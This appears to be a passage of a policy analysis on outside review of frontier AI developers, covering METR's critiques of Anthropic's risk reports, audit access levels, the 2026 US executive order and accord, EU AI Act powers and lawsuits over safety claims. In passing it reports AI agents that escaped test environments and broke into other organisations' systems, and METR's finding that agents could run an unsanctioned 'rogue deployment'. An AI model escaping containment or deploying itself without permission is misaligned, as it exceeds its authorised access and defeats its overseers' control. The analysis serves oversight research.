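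The redactions in the pilot covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ, and the status of its internal research. METR accepted the redactions, but its conclusions depended partly on the removed passages about differences between models, so it asked Anthropic to summarise those passages for the public. Anthropic added a description of the kind of evidence METR had seen, without the figures.

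### The May 2026 review of automated research

METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) about the danger that AI could automate research and speed up progress more than society could manage. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Its main evidence was again the survey of 16 employees, but this time METR saw the questions.

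METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest probability employees could choose in Anthropic's survey was "<50%", so sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it impossible. Anthropic also told employees at the start that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, and one table's heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could have nudged people towards reassuring answers. It also doubted that employees can judge such things well, because its earlier experiments had found that developers misjudge how AI affects their work.

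METR also learned that one of the five employees who had first given a worrying answer never directly gave a new one. Anthropic had reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but 15 had answered no and one had not answered directly. The error is small, but readers of the public report could not have found it. Checking the redactions would not have revealed it either, because Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in this section.

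The review also raised an objection that did not require private evidence. Ruling out full automation of research doesn't rule out the danger, because AI could greatly accelerate research without automating all of it. For example, AI could run every experiment while people still chose the direction.

METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. For outside review of justifications, METR's rejection of Anthropic's argument is more important than its agreement with the conclusion.

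METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against helping with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. The gap covered roughly 133 million exchanges involving about 50,000 people. Anthropic found no clear misuse, but it raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR might have missed the problem too, since Anthropic had not considered its contractors' systems a source of risk. Even so, a good review of one section is not a reason to trust the rest of a report.

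### Anthropic's rules for external review

All three reviews were experiments by agreement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now sets out when a review must happen, and the trigger is narrow. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic must obtain at least one full external review if a risk report meets two conditions together:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, the threshold for automated AI research that also appears in Anthropic's commitments about competitors.
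- It is "significantly redacted", which means that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this description.

The May review is evidence against the apparent assumption that the public can judge a report for itself if little is redacted. METR found the miscounted answer and the wording of the survey only because it could see material that had never been in the report, so even an unredacted copy would not have revealed them.

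Since April, the Trust has also been able to require a review of any risk report. It did not use this power for the August 2026 report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises that report for disclosing alarming facts that Anthropic could have kept to itself, but thinks the Trust should at least request a review next time. The August report would have been a good candidate for review because it raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models and covered an internal model more capable than any the company had released.

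Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. They must be experts in testing for dangerous abilities, including how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the staff who do the work and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The staff and managers also may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, though Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers.

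Anthropic sends external reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By the time reviewers receive the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the external review finished before the board and the Trust begin theirs. The 30-day deadline is also tight. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 report 29 days after starting, but the pilot took about ten weeks and the May review about nine.

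Reviewers must answer four questions about the redactions: what kind of material Anthropic removed, whether its stated reasons are correct, whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency, and whether they affect any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report. The balancing question resembles the last stage of the proportionality test, but none of the four clearly covers necessity. A redaction can be correctly labelled and reasonably balanced even though a summary would have protected the secret equally well. METR asked for such a summary in the pilot, although no rule required it to.

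The same issue arose in August, when Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and had it review a draft of the risk report. According to The Next Web, the critique objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident, one of the most informative about its models' behaviour, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. The critique acknowledged that a developer's own model is not an independent reviewer. But an outside reviewer with similar access could have established whether an abstract version was possible.

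### Assurance levels and access levels

A favourable review tells readers little unless they know what evidence the reviewer saw and what it took on the company's word. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that make this clear. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can conclude that the company's argument holds together if that information is true. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and take less on trust, so they can vouch for more of the facts. At the highest level, they verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Only at this level could they conclude that the company is probably not hiding something that would overturn its case.

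By this standard, METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports rank near the bottom. The reviews lasted only weeks and covered one argument at a time, and METR accepted many answers it could not check. This is not a criticism of METR, which was open about these limits, but they restrict what Anthropic can claim from the reviews.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a separate scale for access to the model itself. Its three levels combine access to the model with information about it, and the paper treats the time available as a further factor. The level of access matters most when a test finds no dangerous ability, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have lacked the means to bring it out. A test that does bring out a dangerous ability shows that the model has it, whatever the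 level of access.

| Access level | What the evaluator gets | What a failure to find a danger would support |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access (sending requests and reading answers) and minimal information | The danger did not appear under these test conditions |
| AL2 | Grey-box access (some view of the model's workings, or control over them) and substantial information | The danger is less likely, because the evaluator could rule out some reasons for missing it |
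| AL3 | White-box access (the model's internals) and comprehensive information | The danger is probably absent, if the evaluator also had enough time and skill |

A larger METR project shows the value of more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave it unpublished information about how they used those models. This time, METR made its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission) but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Someone testing only the public products could not have reached this conclusion. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the depth of access allowed METR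 to state it without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

But even complete access to a model would not show why its developer released it. For that, a reviewer needs access to the company's records and staff.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

METR is funded by donors, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, that of an auditor paid by the client it audits. But it still depends on developers for access. Anthropic's rules address this dependence by excluding any team that relies "entirely" on further work with Anthropic and similar companies for its income and standing. METR qualifies because of its donors, but the word "entirely" makes the rule lenient, and much of METR's reputation comes from seeing what others can't. A stricter rule might leave nobody qualified, since few organisations have the necessary expertise and most of those acquired it by working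 with developers.

The developer's power to choose its reviewer makes this dependence worse. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to appoint a reviewer, which is a real safeguard, but it can decide whom to propose. A reviewer hoping to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be.

The agreements for both 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports let the company veto publication altogether, but it did not do so. METR rephrased one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 had changed since Opus 4.5, and reports no redactions in the May review. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. Still, even an unused veto can influence a reviewer's wording. METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic remove only sensitive information.

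Anthropic's written rules promise that reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The *Frontier Risk Report* had similar terms. Each company could approve which of its unpublished evidence appeared, but had "no editorial control", according to METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

The May review is the best evidence that METR can be independent under these conditions, because in it METR told the public that a company with a veto had failed to support its conclusion. But one such review doesn't show what METR would do if it found a critical problem just before an important release, when publishing would harm the developer far more.

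Reviewers can also become too involved in the work they judge. Before the pilot, a few METR employees had commented informally on early drafts of Anthropic's report. During the pilot, the two organisations exchanged revisions until METR's list of issues had shrunk from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor. This gave the public a better report, but it meant METR was assessing an argument it had helped improve. Publishing the original review alongside the updated one, as METR did in 2026, is an easy and effective remedy.

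Reviewers need access to employees as well as documents. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed was partly about contact with METR. If employees become afraid to talk to outside evaluators, reviewers will get more of their answers from managers and lawyers, whatever access their contracts give them.

### Reviewing the risk or the reason for a decision

METR's reviews judged how dangerous Anthropic's models were and how well Anthropic had argued about that danger. They did not judge whether the benefits of release outweighed the danger, whether a delay would have been better, or whether Anthropic's stated reasons were its actual reasons. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case had the same limit, since its reviewers could not tell which decision the safety case supported. I know of no published review that has fully tested a frontier developer's reason for a decision.

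METR came closest with the staff survey, which was Anthropic's main evidence in February for deciding that Opus 4.6 did not need an affirmative case for safety under the old policy. METR later tested this factual basis for the decision and showed that it was weak. But Anthropic had abolished the requirement by the time METR published the May review, and nobody asked METR whether the company should have given itself the benefit of the doubt.

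Anthropic's current rules would allow a broader review. Reviewers may dispute any of a risk report's key claims, including its argument that the benefits justify the risks and any claims about rivals. The August report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier developer. This is the kind of argument that most favours the company making it, but the Trust asked no outsider to assess it. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but this covers only whether it followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

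The pilot suggests how a reviewer could test a developer's stated reason for a decision. For example, safety and computing costs are rival explanations for Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April. The reviewer would ask Anthropic to write down why it withheld the model, then interview people who work on safeguards, computing capacity and sales before they saw that answer. It would compare the written answer and the interviews with documents from before the announcement, such as capacity forecasts and drafts of the conditions for release. The safety explanation would gain a lot of support if the forecasts showed ample capacity while tests showed that the safeguards were failing. Drafts that tied release to falling costs and hardly mentioned safeguards would weaken it somewhat.

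This review would not require access to the model, so it would create little risk of theft or misuse. But it would need different skills, because METR's researchers are experts on AI models, and reading budgets and board papers is closer to the work of an accountant or a lawyer. Anthropic could appoint both kinds of reviewer, since its rules allow several reviewers to share a report.

Developers' willingness to cooperate is the harder problem. Questions about motive are more embarrassing than questions about test results, and a company can decline to answer them or invite a different reviewer next time. METR has obtained a good deal of evidence by asking persistently, but it cannot compel a developer to hand over a document.

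## Reviews arranged or required by governments

A government can make it illegal for a developer to withhold a document that METR could only ask for. The United States has mostly chosen not to do this, and in 2026 the Trump administration set up two voluntary arrangements, one for testing models before release and one for auditing developers' safeguards. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand evidence and fine a company that withholds it.

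### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, while Anthropic was still restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mainly concerns cybersecurity. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a testing framework that developers could choose to join. The framework has three parts:

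1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides this using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, in order to protect critical infrastructure.

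The developer therefore submits a model. The order does not call for a risk report, a safety case or an explanation of why the developer wants to release the model.

Confidentiality rules protect the developer's intellectual property, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the government can use the 30 days to raise concerns with a developer in confidence. The public might never learn that the government had found a problem, or that the developer had released the model anyway. A developer could truthfully announce that the government had tested its model, but outsiders could not find out the results.

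Press reports usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release, but the order's text refers to release to trusted partners, which can come much earlier. Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview in April and released a model of the same class to the public in June. If the 30 days came before public release, the government could have seen such a model a month after the partners did. Under either interpretation, a developer can use the model internally first, as Anthropic did for six weeks.

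The 30-day time limit is also short. EY reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Thirty days may be enough to run tests that the NSA has already prepared, but METR's fastest review of an Anthropic risk report took 29 days and covered only one argument about one model.

The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the government issued the directive that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After that, a developer may not feel free to decline a voluntary test. EY notes that some opponents of the order worried about the risks to companies that do not take part.

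### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not release it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds were classified, though the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the companies under review knew more about the rules than the public did.

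On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations asked Trump to release it. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other groups accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security, but argued that it has a duty to disclose the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it.

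The coalition has the stronger argument. Secrecy is reasonable for the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. Neither reason applies to the basic procedure, such as who sees the results and what happens after a bad one. The White House is therefore withholding more than it has good reason to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

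The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question is important for outside review because Britain's AI Security Institute ran the most direct outside test of Mythos Preview.

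Some critics worry more about how the government will use its discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction. But he told the Associated Press that leaving so much to the NSA director could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Publishing the procedure would help a company show that the government had treated it differently from its rivals, though the danger would remain.

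### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is two pages long and creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

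The accord sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from all three. The accord gave no dates, but the White House announced some after a meeting on 3 December, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes them.

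| Commitment | Dates announced in December | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How demanding the minimum must be |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December | Whether it can stop a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December | Who qualifies, what independence means, and when the work must finish |
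| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January | What follows if it finds a breach |

*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune commentary by Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, is the best-known criticism of the third commitment. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what makes that person independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. A developer might hire a firm that had helped design the safeguards it was checking, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excluded the largest risks.

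Schellman sells AI assessments, as the article discloses, so stricter rules could bring it business. Anyone can see the gaps in the accord, so this interest is no reason to doubt them, but it does call for more care with one of Desai's remedies, accreditation "where appropriate". Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it could also favour established firms over research groups like METR, whose knowledge of AI models let it find the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey. Desai does accept that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals.

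Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December and convenes its board committee on 31 January, the auditor has 31 days to do the work. METR's reviews of single risk reports took four to ten weeks. A company could therefore meet every deadline even if its directors met to review compliance before the auditor had found anything.

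The board committee may also lack independence, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and directors who displease him can lose their seats. An auditor who reports only to such a committee has no one else to tell if it ignores a warning, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and defended self-policing, arguing that outsiders find it very hard to get into such complex models. His argument has some merit, since few people have the expertise. But METR and the British institute have both examined these models and found things their developers had missed, and the accord itself requires companies to hire an outsider.

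The administration may yet fill some of these gaps. An AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, began a 120-day programme on 15 October. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law over time. Defining independence would be a good place to start, because it would take little effort and companies are choosing their auditors now.

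### How companies kept their 2023 commitments

The White House previously sought voluntary commitments in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made promises to the Biden administration about testing, security and public reporting. Nine more companies joined later. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the original seven companies' promises. The Associated Press's O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The 2026 accord does not specify this either.

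In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to grade all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

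A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection a company had promised. The company may still have protected its weights and had good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The study is strong evidence that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises, but only weak evidence that companies had broken them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

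OpenAI's high score also needs careful reading, because a company can score well by publishing many documents. OpenAI's disclosure was good in 2025, but after these grades were given, a dispute arose over whether it had followed its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, and its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The record suggests that companies will take some real action under the 2026 accord, especially where they can easily show what they have done. A company can easily announce that it has hired an auditor, but outsiders will find it as hard to tell whether the auditor saw the right evidence, and whether the company fixed what the auditor found, as it was to tell whether model weights were secure. The new accord is better in one respect, because an auditor with access could confirm facts that a company can't safely publish, though someone outside the company would have to learn what the auditor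 found.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has had stronger powers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine developers for giving incomplete or misleading answers, as well as for breaking the main rules.

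These powers cover most of what the White House accord leaves out. The Commission chooses its own experts, decides what they need to see and can punish a developer that refuses, so it doesn't depend on the developer's willingness to invite it back.

The first test of the powers concerns the incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, citing Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month.

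Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover this kind of testing, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market. On this view, an agent's escape during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model is part of exempt research, however much damage the agent does.

The wording gives this argument real support, but there are three difficulties with it:

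- The exemption covers the period before a model reaches the market, so it is a weak defence for a test of a model already on sale.
- It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent attacking a real company's servers is certainly in the real world, although the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the attack.
- Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks that arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

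The Commission could probably use the third point to ask how a company that already sells frontier models in Europe manages development of its next one. It would have more trouble with a model the developer never intends to sell. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers are weakest for unreleased models, which are also the models that California's law lets developers keep out of public view.

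### Anthropic's leaked bill

A developer can also try to write the rules for its own review. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already under consideration. They had three main complaints:

- Outside evaluators would not need a licence.
- The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
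- Federal law would override some state laws.

Anthropic replied that it would rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". This deals with the third complaint but not the other two.

The second of these is the most serious. It puts the burden of proof on the government, although the developer holds most of the evidence, and the word "imminent" makes that burden harder to meet. Suppose a company's tests suggest that thieves could probably steal a dangerous model within a year. The risk might be catastrophic, but a judge could reasonably find that it was not imminent. The rule would work best against a danger that was already obvious, when a court order might come too late.

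However, there is a respectable argument for involving a court. In June the government forced two of Anthropic's models offline with a letter that gave no details, and a judge might have required the government to give its reasons. A bill could keep that protection and still lower the standard. For example, it could let the government pause a release for a few weeks on reasonable suspicion while officials gather evidence, and require a court order for a longer pause.

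Whether to license evaluators is harder to decide. Licensing could exclude unqualified evaluators, but a hostile government could also use it to exclude critical ones. A legal definition of independence and a duty to disclose conflicts of interest might achieve much of the benefit with less of that risk.

The leak is also evidence about Anthropic's consistency, because a reviewer could compare the private draft with the company's public statements. Anthropic has publicly favoured letting third parties judge developers' safety arguments, and has defended its decision to continue partly by saying that one company can't solve a collective problem alone. A company that believes this should want a strong law. The draft looks weaker than those statements would suggest, though a lobbyist might reply that a modest bill that passes does more good than a strict one that fails. In November Anthropic's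 chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly proposed broader government powers, including the power to block risky training.

Congress had other options. In June two House members, one from each party, published a draft of more than 250 pages that would make outside audits mandatory and protect whistleblowers, while overriding state laws on model development for three years. EY, which described the draft, thought that Congress was unlikely to pass any sweeping AI law in 2026. (Like Schellman, EY sells assurance services.)

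### Reviews of safety and reviews of reasons

These arrangements mostly examine whether a model or its safeguards are safe. Few of them ask why the developer made a decision.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer examines | Whether it covers the developer's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 framework | A model's cyber capabilities | The order does not ask for them |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | Not among the four commitments |
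| European AI Act and code | Compliance, risks and safeguards | Partly, since signatories of the code must justify going ahead |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Imminent catastrophic risk, if the government goes to court | Only so far as they bear on that risk |

A safety review can still disprove a developer's stated reason for restricting a model. For example, if a developer says it is withholding a model because of its hacking ability, the NSA could find that the model can barely hack. But confirming the danger wouldn't show that the restriction was necessary, or that computing costs weren't the main reason for it. The NSA's findings would also be classified, so the public might not learn that the stated reason was false.

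The European arrangement comes closest to reviewing a decision, because the Commission can use its legal powers to ask for the evidence behind the justifications that the code's signatories submit. It has much less reason to examine a competitiveness justification, because a claim about China has little to do with whether a company has met its duties under the AI Act.

### Governments that want to win the race

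None of these arrangements makes anyone responsible for checking competitiveness claims. The US government knows more than any company about China's military plans and secret programmes, which would make it an obvious candidate, but it also wants the US to win the AI race. The June order begins by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and refers to America's "global AI dominance". Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May because he didn't want to hinder the American lead. On the day of the accord he described a race with no "second place", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

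The competitiveness argument against regulation also has a consistency problem. In 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued for relief from regulation because the American lead was narrow. In September 2026 Trump promised not to stifle AI and added that "we're leading by a lot". The lead may have grown in those 18 months. But if a narrow lead and a wide one both count against regulation, the size of the lead isn't deciding the question, and a reviewer who would oppose regulation in either case will have little interest in measuring it.

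The government does not always believe what developers tell it. It opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos Preview, forced Fable 5 offline a few days after release, and was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. The greater danger may therefore be that officials accept a claim about China from a company they like and reject the same claim from one they don't.

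The Commission has a different conflict of interest, because Europe wants a stronger AI industry of its own and both companies the Commission is questioning are American. That does not make its questions wrong, and an agent breaking into other people's systems warrants an inquiry wherever its developer is based. But the Commission should be able to show that it would ask a European developer the same questions after a similar incident.

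One remedy is to separate the facts from the judgement, as the WTO panel did when it decided for itself whether Russia faced an emergency. Government agencies can establish some of the facts about a race better than anyone else. When CAISI estimated how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier, it chose its tests in advance, which made it harder to aim for a convenient answer. An agency could similarly estimate how many months a proposed rule would cost American developers, and publish as much of its reasoning as secrecy allows.

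The officials who are trying to win the race should not also decide whether the months gained are worth the harm to other people. A legislature is better placed to decide, even though most of its members want to win too, because it can take evidence in public from the people who would be harmed. A court could then check whether the government had applied the resulting law evenly. Both would need staff with security clearances, or an agency could settle the argument by citing evidence that nobody else was allowed to see.

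## Legal action over misleading safety claims

Safety claims are also subject to consumer protection laws much older than AI. American law treats a developer's claim to customers that its product is safe like any other product claim, and officials can use subpoenas to find out what the company knew. In 2026 Florida and California sued OpenAI under laws of this kind, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated both OpenAI and Anthropic. These are still only accusations and inquiries, and as of early December no court appears to have decided whether any of the disputed claims was misleading.

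### When a company must be able to support a claim

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy that the FTC (1983) set out in a letter to Congress, a statement or omission is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to mislead consumers.
- Those consumers are interpreting it reasonably.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their decision to buy or use the product.

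The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so it can win without settling whether executives were sincere. Safety claims easily meet the third condition, materiality, and FTC guidance lists them as an example of material claims.

An advertiser must also have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before making it. Lawyers call the supporting evidence substantiation. A company without adequate evidence breaks this rule even if its claim later turns out to be true. In court, the FTC still has to show that the evidence was inadequate. But a company can't defend a safety claim by saying it never looked for problems, so it has less to gain from not looking.

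The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the claim. If a company advertises that "tests prove" something, the FTC expects it to have those tests. If the advertisement cites no particular evidence, the standard depends on factors such as how much harm a false claim would do and what experts consider adequate. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires competent and reliable scientific evidence for claims about safety features. A first violation of Section 5 usually leads to an order instead of a fine, but a company that has received this notice and then knowingly breaks the rule can face civil penalties.

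The FTC applied these principles to an AI product in 2024, when it accused Evolv Technologies of overstating how well its scanners detected weapons in schools. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, needs no substantiation. The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. A claim is more likely to count as factual if someone could check it.

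### Two sentences about safety

Suppose a developer advertises that "our safety filters check every conversation, all the time". This is a factual claim, and the developer's logs could prove it false. If the filters failed to run on one conversation in a thousand, they would miss a million conversations out of a billion. Customers would also reasonably assume that the filters work, so the developer would need tests showing that they catch most dangerous requests.

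Anthropic's filters against biological weapons failed to run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, so such a gap is realistic. But a customer would probably take "every conversation" to mean conversations with customers, so a gap limited to contractors might not make the advertisement misleading.

On its own, OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is probably puffery. A defender could point to the company's safety team and a critic to that team's small budget, but neither would settle whether the statement is true.

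The law generally tolerates vague promises as puffery, but context can make them grounds for a lawsuit. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, investors sued over the company's assurances that safety came first. Massey had combined those assurances with accident rates that the investors said were false. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case on the ground that the assurances were puffery, and it settled for $265 million. A developer therefore takes on more legal risk when it supports a general promise with specific figures. This unfortunately rewards companies for being vague, even though specific figures give the public something to check.

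### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance. According to Orlando Weekly, it opens with a screenshot in which OpenAI describes its parental controls as "Built with safety in mind", and the state rejects that description with its first words, "Not so."

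Florida challenges both specific and general statements by OpenAI. The company had advertised that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", which falls between the two sentences above in specificity. "Helps" is a weak claim, but "by default" suggests protection that works without anyone switching it on. Florida also argues that OpenAI falsely presented safety as a core part of its mission, falsely claimed to test ChatGPT adequately, and exaggerated how reliably ChatGPT handles complex tasks.

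| What Florida alleges | Claim it bears on | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT encouraged or assisted several people who killed themselves or others | ChatGPT is safe | Shows grave failures, but not how common they are |
| Parents get alerts only if someone has chosen to link their account to the child's | Teenagers are safe "by default" | OpenAI may have other protections that work automatically |
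| OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for one week instead of months, in order to launch before Google | OpenAI tests adequately | Concerns one older model |
| A safety team promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power received 1% to 2% | Safety is core to the mission | OpenAI had promised the 20% over four years |
| AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about world events | ChatGPT is reliable | The study covered several companies' chatbots |

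The allegation about parental controls is the most useful for testing the claim about teenagers because it concerns what the product did while OpenAI was advertising it. The allegation about GPT-4o concerns whether OpenAI had a reasonable basis for its claims. But Florida quotes statements that were still online in June 2026, so the state would also need evidence about later models to show that OpenAI lacked a reasonable basis for them.

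The figures on computing power give "core to our mission" a measurable meaning, but a company could spend little on one safety team and a lot on safety elsewhere. Florida takes much of its account of OpenAI's internal decisions from a New Yorker article and other press reports. If the case proceeds, the state can demand the underlying documents.

OpenAI did not immediately respond when asked about the suit, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). It has answered one of the most serious allegations in another case, brought in 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards. If true, this weakens the claim that OpenAI had no protections, but also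 suggests that a distressed teenager could get around them.

The first dispute in Florida's case was over which court should hear it. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had moved the case to federal court. In September a judge returned it to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). That ruling concerned jurisdiction and did not decide whether OpenAI had misled anyone.

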